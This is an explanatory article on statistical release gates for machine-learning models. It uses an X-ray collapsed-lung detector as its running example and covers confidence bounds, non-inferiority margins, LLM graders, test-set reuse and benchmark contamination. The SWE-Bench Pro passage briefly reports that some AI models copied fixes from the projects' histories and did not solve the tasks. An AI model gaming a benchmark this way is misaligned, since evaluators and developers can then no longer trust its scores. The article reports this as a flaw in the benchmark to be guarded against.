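With a one-sided 95% confidence bound, a system whose true sensitivity is only 90% has at most a 5% chance of passing. The FDA filings above used the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval, which is stricter because it reduces that maximum chance to 2.5%. The candidate would still pass at that level, with a bound of 0.904. At a one-sided confidence of 99%, the bound would be 0.899 and the candidate would fail.

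A lower confidence level may be reasonable if the team can easily reverse the decision. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), a framework for updating models in use, uses a one-sided error level of about 16% when it compares two versions on a fraction of live traffic. The conventional 5% level would require roughly twice as many cases.

Stricter rules also block more good candidates. A candidate with a true sensitivity of 93% has about a 73% chance of finding at least 462 of 500 collapsed lungs, so it would fail more than a quarter of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the maker would need about 600 X-rays with a collapsed lung. A candidate with a true sensitivity of 92% would need more than 1,300 for the same chance, because the required number rises steeply as the true rate approaches the threshold.

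All these figures assume that the cases are independent. If the 500 X-rays came from 250 patients with two images each, and the software always gave both images the same result, the test would have only 250 independent cases and the candidate's bound would fall just below 0.90. Real data usually fall between full independence and this complete dependence within pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard-error formula for grouped, or clustered, cases that adds a term for how much results within a group vary together.

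### Who bears the burden of proof

The maker could also reverse the rule and release the candidate unless the test shows that its sensitivity is below 90%. Both rules use the same threshold and 95% confidence, but an inconclusive result would block release under the original rule and allow it under the reversed one. The table shows the minimum number of detections each rule would require.

| Collapsed lungs in the test set | Release unless sensitivity is proved to be below 90% | Release only if sensitivity is proved to be at least 90% |
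|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 (80%) | No result is good enough |
| 100 | 85 (85%) | 96 (96%) |
| 500 | 439 (88%) | 462 (92%) |

When a gate's results will serve as evidence for an outsider, it is better to require the maker to prove adequate performance, which is harder to do with a small test set. Under the reversed rule, a system passes unless the test shows that its performance is inadequate. The maker can then make the test easier to pass by using fewer images, so a pass may only mean that the maker did little testing.

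*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) studies the same difference for updates to a model already in use, comparing three rules. A point-estimate rule releases the candidate if the measured loss is within the tolerance. A no-detected-harm rule blocks it only if the test proves a larger loss. A non-inferiority rule releases it only if the test proves that the loss is within the tolerance. In the paper's simulation, each slice had 512 cases and the tolerance was 2 points. The candidate lost 2.2 points on one slice and improved on all the others. The table shows how often each rule released it.

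| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| No detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The no-detected-harm rule became weaker as the number of slices grew because Zhang and colleagues applied a standard correction that requires stronger evidence of harm when a team makes many comparisons. Releasing this candidate would do little damage, since its loss exceeds the tolerance by only 0.2 points. But the rule can also release candidates with much larger losses if the measurement is noisy. In another calculation by Zhang and colleagues, the true loss was four times the tolerance, and the no-detected-harm rule still released the candidate 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for the non-inferiority rule.

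### Comparing the candidate with the current release

A non-inferiority rule needs a margin, which is the largest loss against the current release that the maker will accept. The candidate does not have to be better than the current release. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this comparison for a new model with other advantages, such as lower cost or simpler implementation, and sets the margin before the test.

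Both releases read the same 500 X-rays, so the maker can compare them image by image.

| | Candidate finds the collapse | Candidate misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Current release finds it** | 448 | 12 |
| **Current release misses it** | 17 | 23 |

The candidate gains 17 cases and loses 12, a net gain of five cases, or 1.0 percentage point. The uncertainty comes mainly from the 29 images on which the releases disagree. The standard error of the difference is √(29/500 − 0.01²) / √500, or about 1.08 points, and the one-sided 95% lower bound is 1.0 − 1.645 × 1.08, or about −0.8 points. The candidate passes if the margin is 2 points and fails if it is 0.5.

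If the maker had only the two totals, 465 and 460, it would have to treat them as results from separate sets of images. The standard error would rise to 1.67 points and the lower bound would fall to −1.7, so the candidate would fail the test with a 1-point margin that it passes on the paired results. Pairing helps because some images are hard for both releases, so drawing many hard images lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference. In this example, an unpaired comparison would need about 1,200 X-rays for each release to be as precise.

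McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses only the disagreements. If the two releases were equally good, each of the 29 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and the candidate would win 17 or more of them about 23% of the time. It would need at least 20 wins to show an improvement at the 5% level. The result supports the claim that the candidate is not much worse, but it is weak evidence that it is better.

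#### Choosing the margin

The maker should derive the margin from the harm it is prepared to accept. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that does not matter in practice, fixed before anyone sees the data. But the paper also notes that its own 2-point margin is the smallest its paired comparisons can show, a limit set by the size of the test. For the X-ray software, a 2-point margin allows two more missed collapses among every 100 patients who have one. If the maker considers that too many, it needs a larger test set to support a smaller margin.

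Margins in medicine can be much wider. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia, which allowed a difference of 8 points. The measured difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9. A maker could not use this trial to justify an 8-point margin for the X-ray software, because taking less antibiotic is itself a benefit and the candidate may offer nothing comparable.

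The size of the margin largely determines how many cases the maker needs. To show that one version is better than another, *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* uses the formula

n ≥ ((z_α√ψ + z_β√(ψ − δ²)) / δ)²

where ψ is the share of cases on which only one version is right and δ is the true difference in accuracy. The values z_α and z_β depend on the confidence level and the desired chance of success, and are 1.645 and 0.84 for 95% and 80%. For a non-inferiority rule, the maker can approximate the answer by adding the margin to δ in the denominator. The table uses the 5.8% disagreement found in the X-ray test and shows how many collapsed lungs the test set would need for an 80% chance of passing.

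| Margin | If the releases are equally good | If the candidate is truly 1 point better |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 900 | 400 |
| 1 point | 3,600 | 900 |
| 0.5 points | 14,300 | 1,600 |
| None (candidate must be better) | No number is enough | 3,600 |

With 500 cases and a 2-point margin, a candidate exactly as good as the current release would pass only about 58% of the time. A team that has no more data and instead accepts any candidate that scores higher may accept updates that are no real improvement. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) tested that policy on several collections of datasets and found that between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better, or worse, on separate data. For measured gains of at most half a point, the share was between 38% and 64%. It fell to 1.7% or less when the lower bound of the gain had to exceed a minimum and each update was chosen and judged on different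 data.

A strict rule can also reject improvements. *TAME* (2026) tested rules for accepting edits to a language model's instructions (its prompt). Without a margin, meaning a minimum required gain, 45% of accepted edits brought no gain, and in seven of ten runs a deployed prompt scored more than 0.02 below an earlier one. Requiring a gain of at least one standard error prevented such falls and produced about the same final improvement with a third of the edits. A margin of two standard errors blocked every edit in two of the ten runs and gave a final result 0.02 lower. The experiment used small samples and an already strong prompt, so it shows the trade-off under difficult conditions and does not establish that one standard error is the right margin for other systems.

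#### Newly failed cases and gradual losses

An average doesn't show which patients gain and which lose. If the candidate had corrected 60 of the current release's errors but made 55 new ones, the difference would still be +1.0 point, but many more patients would face a miss that the current release would have avoided. With 500 images, so many disagreements would widen the uncertainty enough for the candidate to fail the 2-point rule, but it would pass with a large enough test set. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that a slice's average can stay level while some previously correct cases become wrong.

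The pass rule should therefore set a separate limit on newly failed cases. The 12 lost cases are 2.6% of the 460 that the current release found, so the candidate would pass if the limit were 3% of cases as measured. If the maker required 95% confidence that the true share was below 3%, the candidate would fail, because the upper bound is about 4.2%. Radiologists should also look at the 12 images, since a newly missed large collapse may matter more than several small ones.

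Small losses can accumulate too. Five releases could each lose 1 point of sensitivity and pass a 2-point rule, but together reduce sensitivity from 92% to 87%. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this bio-creep and found that it occurred regularly in simulations of approval policies that did not control the rate of errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with one fixed reference or limiting the total loss over time. An absolute minimum of 90% also limits the total loss, which is a good reason to use it alongside the comparison with the current release.

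### A threshold built from the provider's own figures

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, a framework that turns AI Act requirements into automatic checks, combine an absolute minimum with a tolerated loss:

threshold = max(floor, declared baseline − tolerated loss)

The formula was designed for resistance to attacks on generative AI, but it works the same way for sensitivity. The declared baseline is the performance the provider claims in its technical documentation. The floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one is available, a harmonised standard. If the maker of the X-ray software declares 90%, tolerates a loss of 2 points and uses a floor of 85%, the threshold is 88%.

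The formula makes an unstated choice explicit. The pipeline records all three inputs with their sources, so an assessor can ask why the maker tolerates a loss of 2 points or chose that floor. Paul and Nandy do not claim to remove subjective judgement.

The main weakness is that the provider chooses every input. It can lower the threshold as far as the floor by declaring a low baseline or a large tolerated loss, and without a harmonised standard on accuracy it also selects the benchmark on which the floor is based. The framework checks that the threshold is not below the floor, but the formula already guarantees this, so the check can only catch a threshold entered incorrectly, not a floor that is too low.

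The check also ignores sampling error, because it compares the threshold with the measured rate. A candidate that found 440 of 500 collapses would pass at exactly 88%, although its lower confidence bound is about 85%. The maker would then be selling software with a measured sensitivity of 88% while declaring 90%. Requiring the lower confidence bound to reach the threshold would account for sampling error. To keep the measured sensitivity from falling below the declared one, the maker could set the threshold no lower than the figure it declares to customers.

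### Many conditions at once

A real gate checks many things, such as sensitivity, specificity, speed and the results for each hospital. If a good candidate has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent conditions, it has about a 60% chance of passing all ten, so the gate will wrongly block it about 40% of the time.

Whether multiple tests need a statistical correction depends on how the gate combines their results. If a candidate must pass every condition, a harmful candidate has to pass the condition it violates. A valid test at the 5% level allows this at most 5% of the time, however many other conditions there are. Zhang and colleagues show that no further correction is necessary. When they divided the 5% among 32 slices, harmful releases in their simulation fell from 2.6% to 0.05%, but the stricter tests also make it harder for good candidates to pass.

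When one success among many tests is enough, the pass rule needs a correction for the number of tests. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly too harmful and released any that passed at the 5% level. A harmful release occurred 97.5% of the time, compared with 3.0% when they divided the 5% among the candidates. Testing successive candidates on the same images creates a related problem. A team also needs a correction if it compares two models on 20 metrics and announces an improvement on one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore corrects for every pairwise comparison, including those a user might leave out of the report.

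False blocks are harder to fix because doing so usually takes more data. On a slice of 100 collapsed lungs, the size of the scanner B group, a candidate must detect 96 to prove a sensitivity of at least 90%. One with a true sensitivity of 93% has about one chance in six of detecting that many. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues on images of handwritten digits, the gate had only 35 to 37 test images for each digit. It rejected every proposed update, even in a series where further training had raised average accuracy.

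A maker with limited data can apply the strict test to the few metrics and slices where a loss in performance would do the most harm, and have a person review weak results on the others. Before testing, it should decide which metrics and slices get the strict test.

### Language models and automated graders

NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes, says in its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that a language model's answers can vary even when temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. One cause is how the provider batches requests. NAAIMES recommends repeating test runs and calculating in advance how many items the test needs.

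Repeated runs reduce only part of the uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from varying answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a model answers 80% of 200 questions correctly, and a little over half of the variance comes from differences between questions. With one run per question, the standard error is about 2.8 points. Ten runs reduce it to 2.2, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 2.1. A team that treated the 2,000 answers from ten runs as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.9 points, which is far too low.

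How to treat these sources of noise depends on the purpose of the gate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, gives different methods for benchmark accuracy, which is measured on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which extends to similar questions. A team that only wants to know whether a candidate does better on the fixed set can leave out the uncertainty from choosing the questions, but it has to include that uncertainty in any public claim about similar questions. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

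Keller and colleagues also used a generalized linear mixed model, which jointly estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. On data from 22 language models, this often gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages. The method relies on more assumptions about the questions, so a provider that uses it as evidence should state those assumptions and show that it has checked them.

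Using a second language model to grade the answers adds another source of error. The same answers can get a different score if a team changes the grading model or rewords its instructions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the usual standard errors, which ignore such choices, were 53% to 70% too small in tests on safety and political ideology. Collecting more answers only narrows the interval around one grader's score, which makes the interval less likely to contain the true value. Messing recommends a small pilot with different graders and prompts to find which choices affect the result most.

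Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build the grader's errors into the pass rule. Their test starts from the assumption that the language model fails too often, and the evidence has to disprove it. People label a small set of answers, which shows how often the grader catches a wrong answer (its true positive rate, TPR) and how often it marks a correct one as wrong (its false positive rate, FPR). The limit on failures then becomes

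grader's limit = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × tolerated failure rate

Suppose a chatbot may fail on at most 10% of questions, and the grader marks 90% of wrong answers (its TPR) and 5% of correct answers (its FPR) as wrong. If the chatbot failed on exactly 10% of questions, the grader would mark 13.5% of its answers as wrong. If people had labelled 100 wrong and 400 correct answers and the grader had graded another 10,000, the allowance for uncertainty at 95% confidence would be about 1.8 points. The chatbot would then pass only if the grader marked fewer than 11.7% of answers as wrong, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 7.9%.

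Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from estimating the grader's false positive rate on 400 answers. More human labels would reduce it, but automatically grading another 10,000 answers would hardly help. Without correction, a lenient grader could cause a false pass. If it caught only 60% of wrong answers and wrongly rejected 1% of correct ones, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 14% would appear to fail on 9.3% of questions and pass a 10% limit. Feng and colleagues show that a poor grader can make their method less powerful than using the human labels alone.

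An automated grader can also leave difficult answers to people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a grader that searches the web when its confidence is low and, if its confidence stays low, sends the answer for human review. The method limits the error rate among the answers the grader decides, at a stated confidence level. The gate still has to include the human verdicts in the final score, because otherwise the score would cover only the answers that were easy for the grader to judge.

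## Building the held-out test set and reusing it across releases

The calculations behind a pass rule assume that the 500 X-rays with a collapsed lung resemble the ones hospitals will feed into the software, and that they have had no influence on the candidate. The maker can break the first assumption when it collects the images, and the second at any time, even years later, because developers learn a little from every gate run about which models do well on that particular set.

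### Choosing and splitting the cases

The maker starts from the intended use, which specifies the patients, hospitals and scanners, and the findings that count as a collapsed lung. A sound method is to collect every X-ray that several such hospitals took over a fixed period and sample from them at random. Images from a teaching archive are easier to obtain but could make the software look more sensitive than it is, because teachers tend to save clear examples, and commercial software can find nearly all large collapses while missing more than half of the small ones. Because collapsed lungs are rare, the maker will probably have to add extra positive images, which it should also draw at random. It also has to check the share of images from each scanner. Scanner A supplied 400 of the 500 positive images, so if the hospitals that buy the software use scanner B for half of their X-rays, the overall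 sensitivity gives scanner A too much weight.

Next the maker divides the images between training, tuning and testing. Dividing them image by image can cause leakage, where information about the test cases reaches the model before the test. For example, a patient with a collapsed lung may have an X-ray every day while the lung re-expands. These images show the same ribs, the same old fractures and often the same chest tube, so a model trained on Monday's image has an unfair advantage on Tuesday's.

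Suppose 100 of the 500 test images came from patients who also appear in the training data, and the candidate found the collapse in 99 of those images but in only 366 of the other 400. Its total would still be 465, or 93%. On patients who were new to the model, it would have found 91.5%, with a lower confidence bound just under 89%, so it would fail a rule that requires proof of at least 90%. Keeping all of a patient's images in either the training set or the test set prevents this problem.

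X-rays from one hospital also share features such as printed side markers and image processing. A model can learn to recognise the hospital from these and base its guess on how many of that hospital's patients are seriously ill. Testing on a hospital kept entirely out of training exposes this. Splitting by date, with older images for training and newer ones for testing, matches the order in which the software will be used and catches changes in equipment or practice.

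A maker with data from three hospitals may need all three for training. It could then split by patient for the main test and buy a smaller test set from a fourth hospital. However it splits the data, it has to do so before any other step that uses the labels. If it picks the most informative measurements from the whole data set before setting test cases aside, those cases will have helped shape the model.

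### Checking the labels and controlling the set

A wrong label makes a correct answer count as an error, or an error count as correct. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) gives three examples of labelling problems from ImageNet, a large and well-known collection of labelled photographs. A pie is labelled "pizza", a photograph of a rooster and a peacock is labelled only "rooster", and a vehicle that might be a tractor is labelled as a golf cart. Correcting the label fixes the first example. The other two need a different remedy, such as allowing several answers or collecting more information. If a faint line on an X-ray could be the edge of a lung or a fold of skin, for example, a CT scan from the same day might show which it is.

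Even a low rate of labelling errors matters. If 10 of the 500 X-rays did not show a collapse, and the candidate correctly left them unflagged, its true result would be 465 out of 490, or 94.9%. The wrong labels would have lowered its measured result by almost 2 points, about the size of the non-inferiority margin.

Checking only the candidate's 35 misses for labelling errors can raise its score but never lower it, because every correction removes a miss. Radiologists should also recheck a random sample of the images that the candidate flagged, without knowing what the software decided.

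Each correction creates a new version of the test set, and the maker has to rescore the current release on that version. Otherwise the maker would compare the candidate's 465 out of 490 with the old 460 out of 500 and see a gain of 2.9 points. If the current release had also left the 10 removed images unflagged, its new score would be 460 out of 490, and the real gain would be 1.0 point.

Finally, the developers should not be able to open the images or the labels. The pipeline can run the candidate under an account they don't control and return only what they need to know.

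### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

Language models make leakage harder to prevent because their developers train them on much of the public internet. SWE-bench Verified, for example, takes its programming problems from real issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue description and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. To build the set, which it published in August 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

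In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, and the first is that many tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Most often the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that the description had left out.

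About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are flawed. If nobody could solve them from the description alone, a model could not legitimately score much above 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, which left little room to measure further improvement.

The other reason was contamination, a form of leakage in which test problems or their solutions end up in the training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description did not specify, but the model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task for some problems. Google's Gemini 3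 Flash did so for one problem from a prompt that contained little more than the problem's ID number.

These transcripts prove that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores. However, OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. Some tests were weak enough to pass incomplete repairs, so a score on this set can be too high as well as too low. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found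 that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That is reasonably consistent with OpenAI's estimate, because the audit did not count tests that were too lenient. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories instead of solving the tasks.

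OpenAI advises writing test problems privately, or at least protecting published ones with a password and adding canary strings, which are markers that let other developers filter the problems out of training data. Its engineers also used a useful way to check labels, in which each formed an opinion from the task, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the automated analysis.

The test can also change in less obvious ways. Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, uses only 484 of the 500 problems, and in February 2026 Epoch AI substantially upgraded the software that runs the models. Two scores under the same name may therefore come from different tests. The maker of the X-ray software faces a milder version of the contamination problem if it builds on another company's model. That company may have trained the model on public chest X-rays, so the maker should keep those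 out of its test set.

### What each result gives away

Reusing a test set can make its results less reliable even if nobody ever looks at its contents. Suppose the developers retrain the X-ray model 20 times with different random settings, every version has a true sensitivity of 90%, and the gate requires 462 detections out of 500. Each version has about a 4% chance of passing by luck. If the versions made independent errors, the chance that at least one of the 20 would pass would be more than half. Real versions share many errors, which lowers that chance, but developers also build the next version on whichever one did well instead of only trying at random.

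In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the effect on random data. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and one of two labels chosen at random. A simulated analyst picked the 500 measurements that correlated most strongly with the label in the training set, dropped those whose correlation did not hold up in the held-out set, and combined the rest into a classifier. Because the labels were random, no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new cases, yet the analyst's classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the held-out set. The analyst had used the held-out set to choose measurements, so it had become a second training set and could no longer reveal overfitting.

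### Counting the cost with ease.ml/ci

The continuous-integration system ease.ml/ci, by Renggli and colleagues, limits how much a team can reuse a test set before replacing it. The team writes a pass condition using the accuracy of the new model (n), the accuracy of the old one (o), and the share of predictions that differ between them (d). For example, `n - o > 0.02 +/- 0.01` requires a gain of more than 2 percentage points, measured to within 1 point. The team also states how reliable the answer must be, how many models it wants to test, and whether an inconclusive result counts as a pass or a fail. The system calculates how many labelled cases this takes and alerts the team when the set needs replacing. Developers can then use the old set for their own experiments.

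For a condition on the accuracy of a single model, the required number of labels is

n = ln(m / δ) / (2ε²)

where n now stands for the number of labels, ε is the tolerance, δ is the probability of a larger error, and m is the number of different candidates that might come up for testing. Take a tolerance of 2 points (ε = 0.02) and a failure probability of 0.001.

| Use of the test set | Possible candidates (m) | Labels needed |
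|---|---|---|
| One test | 1 | 8,600 |
| 32 tests, all candidates fixed in advance | 32 | 13,000 |
| 32 tests, each candidate chosen after the last result | 2³² | 36,400 |

The last row describes the usual situation in a release pipeline. Developers may build one model after a pass and another after a fail, so 32 results allow for 2³², or about 4.3 billion, histories, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them. Because m is inside a logarithm, this multiplies the number of labels needed by only about four. A fresh test set for each of the 32 candidates would take about 415,000 labels.

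The calculation assumes that developers learn nothing about the test set except pass or fail. They learn more from an exact score, and much more from seeing the misclassified images. Radiologists should review the 12 collapses that the candidate newly misses, but they must not pass those images on to the developers unless the maker is willing to retire them from the test set.

A team needs fewer labels if its developers learn less about the test results. In one mode, ease.ml/ci sends the results to somebody outside the development team, and the 13,000 labels are enough. They are also enough if developers hear about every fail but the team replaces the test set after the first pass, because until then the only possible history is a series of fails. This second option suits a condition that candidates seldom meet, since a product that passes every month would need a new test set every month.

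Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels for 32 tests practical, because two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds per label. Medical test sets can be much harder to build. To measure sensitivity to within 2 points, the X-ray maker would need 36,400 images of collapsed lungs. If 2.2% of patients have one, the maker would need images from more than 1.6 million patients to find that many.

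With only 500 such images, the maker could instead make the pass rule stricter. To keep 95% confidence over 32 tests, each chosen after the previous result, it would divide the permitted 5% chance of error by 2³². A candidate would then have to find 489 of the 500 collapses, compared with 462 for a single test. The current candidate, which found 465, would fail.

Comparing two models takes even more labels, because both accuracies have errors. With the same tolerance and reliability, 32 successive comparisons would need about 149,000 labels. But successive releases usually agree on most cases, and those cases add nothing to the difference in accuracy. If the condition also limits changed predictions to 10%, the formula that ease.ml/ci uses for this situation gives about 16,200. The system can check that limit without any labels, and people then only have to label the cases on which the two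 models disagree.

Renggli and colleagues tried this on eight successive models from a competition to recognise emotions in text. The basic formula required 44,268 labels, but 5,509 were enough because no successive pair differed on more than 10% of predictions. The developer would have wanted to release the last model, but under all three conditions the researchers tested, the second-to-last model stayed in place. Accuracy on the test data supported that choice.

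### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Another way to make a test set last is to control what analysts can learn from it. Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, which the analyst can access only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. Thresholdout works in three steps.

1. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm calculates its score on the training set and on the held-out set.
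2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the algorithm returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the model has not overfitted, meaning that it does about as well on new cases as on those used to build it.
3. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-out score with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

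Thresholdout also adds random noise to the threshold, so the analyst can't find its exact value by trial and error. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. In a second experiment, where 20 of the measurements did carry information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of the models overfit.

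That condition is a problem for large neural networks, which often fit their training data almost perfectly, so nearly every model would exceed the threshold and use up the budget. The mathematics also holds for any other data set in place of the training set, so a maker could compare the held-out score with the score on a separate tuning set. This would help only until the developers overfitted the tuning set.

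Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, add a method called SparseValidate for the kind of yes-or-no question a release gate is used to answer, such as whether accuracy is at least 90%. The method relies on the fact that a record of answers can reveal only a little about the data if it can be described briefly. If almost every answer is the same, listing the positions of the exceptions describes the whole record. By the same reasoning, if a team retires its test set after the third pass, there are only 5,489 possible histories over 32 tests, and the formula above gives about 19,400 labels instead of 36,400.

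*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a similar defence for machine-learning competitions. On Kaggle, a website that hosts them, competitors submit answers for a test set and see their scores on a public ranking. Blum and Hardt show that someone who knows nothing about the task can cheat such a ranking by submitting many sets of random answers, keeping those that score better than chance, and taking a majority vote among them for each case. They simulated this with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. The combined answers scored much better than chance on those 4,000, but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

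The Ladder publishes a new score only if a submission beats the best previous one by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. In the version without fixed settings, the margin is one standard error of the paired difference. For the X-ray software that is 1.08 points, and the candidate's gain over the current release is 1.0 point, so the Ladder would still show 92%. The developers would not learn that the candidate had found five more collapses, so they could not tune the next version to such a small difference.

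Under the cheat's attack, the error of an ordinary ranking grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the Ladder's worst-case error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of that number. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary ranking's error by 10 and the Ladder's worst-case error by about 1.3. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method.

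The method has limits as a release gate because its guarantee covers only the best score so far. It does not cover a candidate that is cheaper or faster but no more accurate, which a non-inferiority rule is meant to let through. The guarantee also assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases needed rises in proportion to the number of accounts. A company has the same problem if several teams test against the same images and each has its own best score.

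### Does reuse do much harm in practice?

All these guarantees assume the worst case, in which developers exploit every hint. Two studies from 2019 suggest that ordinary developers do far less damage to a test set's reliability. In one, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, another set of labelled pictures, after researchers had used the originals for years. Models scored lower on the new images, but those that had done better on the old ones generally still did better. The lower scores could come from overfitting or from small differences between the old and new images, and the study's design made the two causes hard to separate.

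Kaggle splits each competition's test set into a public part, which determines the visible ranking, and a private part, whose scores stay secret until the competition ends. In most competitions the split is random, so a model that does much better on the public part has probably overfitted to it. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little overfitting. Even among the top submissions, overfitting usually lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, although some competitions had tens of thousands of entries.

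Five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy had larger gaps, and each had an explanation. One used a non-random split. Three had a public or private part with only about 90 to 210 cases. The fifth had a test set of about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from just seven people, so the set was effectively very small. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against overfitting. They also doubt that limiting test-set reuse makes machine learning more reliable, and consider distribution shift the more pressing problem.

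Blum and Hardt's explanation for such results is that developers who check only whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

The Kaggle study is good evidence that reuse rarely ruins a large test set, but it is less reassuring for a gate that decides on small differences. An overfit of just under 1 point hardly matters in a competition where models' scores range widely, but the X-ray candidate's entire gain is 1 point, and 500 positive cases are far fewer than 10,000. Sunaryono's experiments showed how often small gains disappear on separate data. Kaggle also kept its labels secret, which gave its competitions some protection from the contamination that spoiled SWE-bench Verified. For language models tested on public problems, contamination is now a greater danger than overfitting from reuse.

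The X-ray maker can borrow Kaggle's design. It would use one test set for every gate run and keep a second one sealed, opening it perhaps once a year or before it declares a new accuracy figure. If the software scores clearly higher on the regular set than on the sealed one, the developers have probably overfitted to the regular set.

### Gradual losses across many approvals

Testing every update on fresh cases does not prevent bio-creep, the accumulation of small permitted losses. If each update may be 1 point worse than the previous version, ten updates could lower the X-ray software's sensitivity from 92% to 82%. Requiring each candidate to come within 1 point of the original release instead would keep sensitivity at 91% or above, apart from measurement error.

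In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Jean Feng, Scott Emerson and Noah Simon compared ways to prevent this. They asked which approval rules would be safe in the kind of change plan the FDA now authorises. In their simulations, an update could be no more than 5 points worse in either sensitivity or specificity, and had to be better in at least one of them.

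In one simulation, the developer's models deteriorated slowly. Each was 2.5 points worse than the approved version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that declined alternated from one model to the next. Every step looked like an acceptable trade-off, but after a few steps both measures were lower. In another simulation, the models improved for 15 rounds and then alternately declined and improved. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

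| What each update is compared with | Slowly deteriorating models | Models that improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| All earlier approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing new versions with the last approved version allowed performance to fall by more than 7 points in the first simulation. Comparing them with the original prevented nearly all of that loss, but in the second simulation it allowed later gains to be lost, because a model's performance could fall far below its peak and still compare well with the weak original. Only comparing them with all earlier approved versions worked well in both simulations.

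For the X-ray software, a fixed original reference sets only a minimum. If a later release reached 96%, a candidate with 91% would still be within 1 point of the original 92%. The maker should therefore also compare each candidate with the best release so far.

The policy in the last row tests a candidate against the earlier versions in order, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Testing each new candidate uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again once those tests fall outside the window. With an endless window, the allowance would eventually run out and the policy could approve almost nothing. A variant of the policy gains extra allowance whenever a new version proves better than the previous benchmark.

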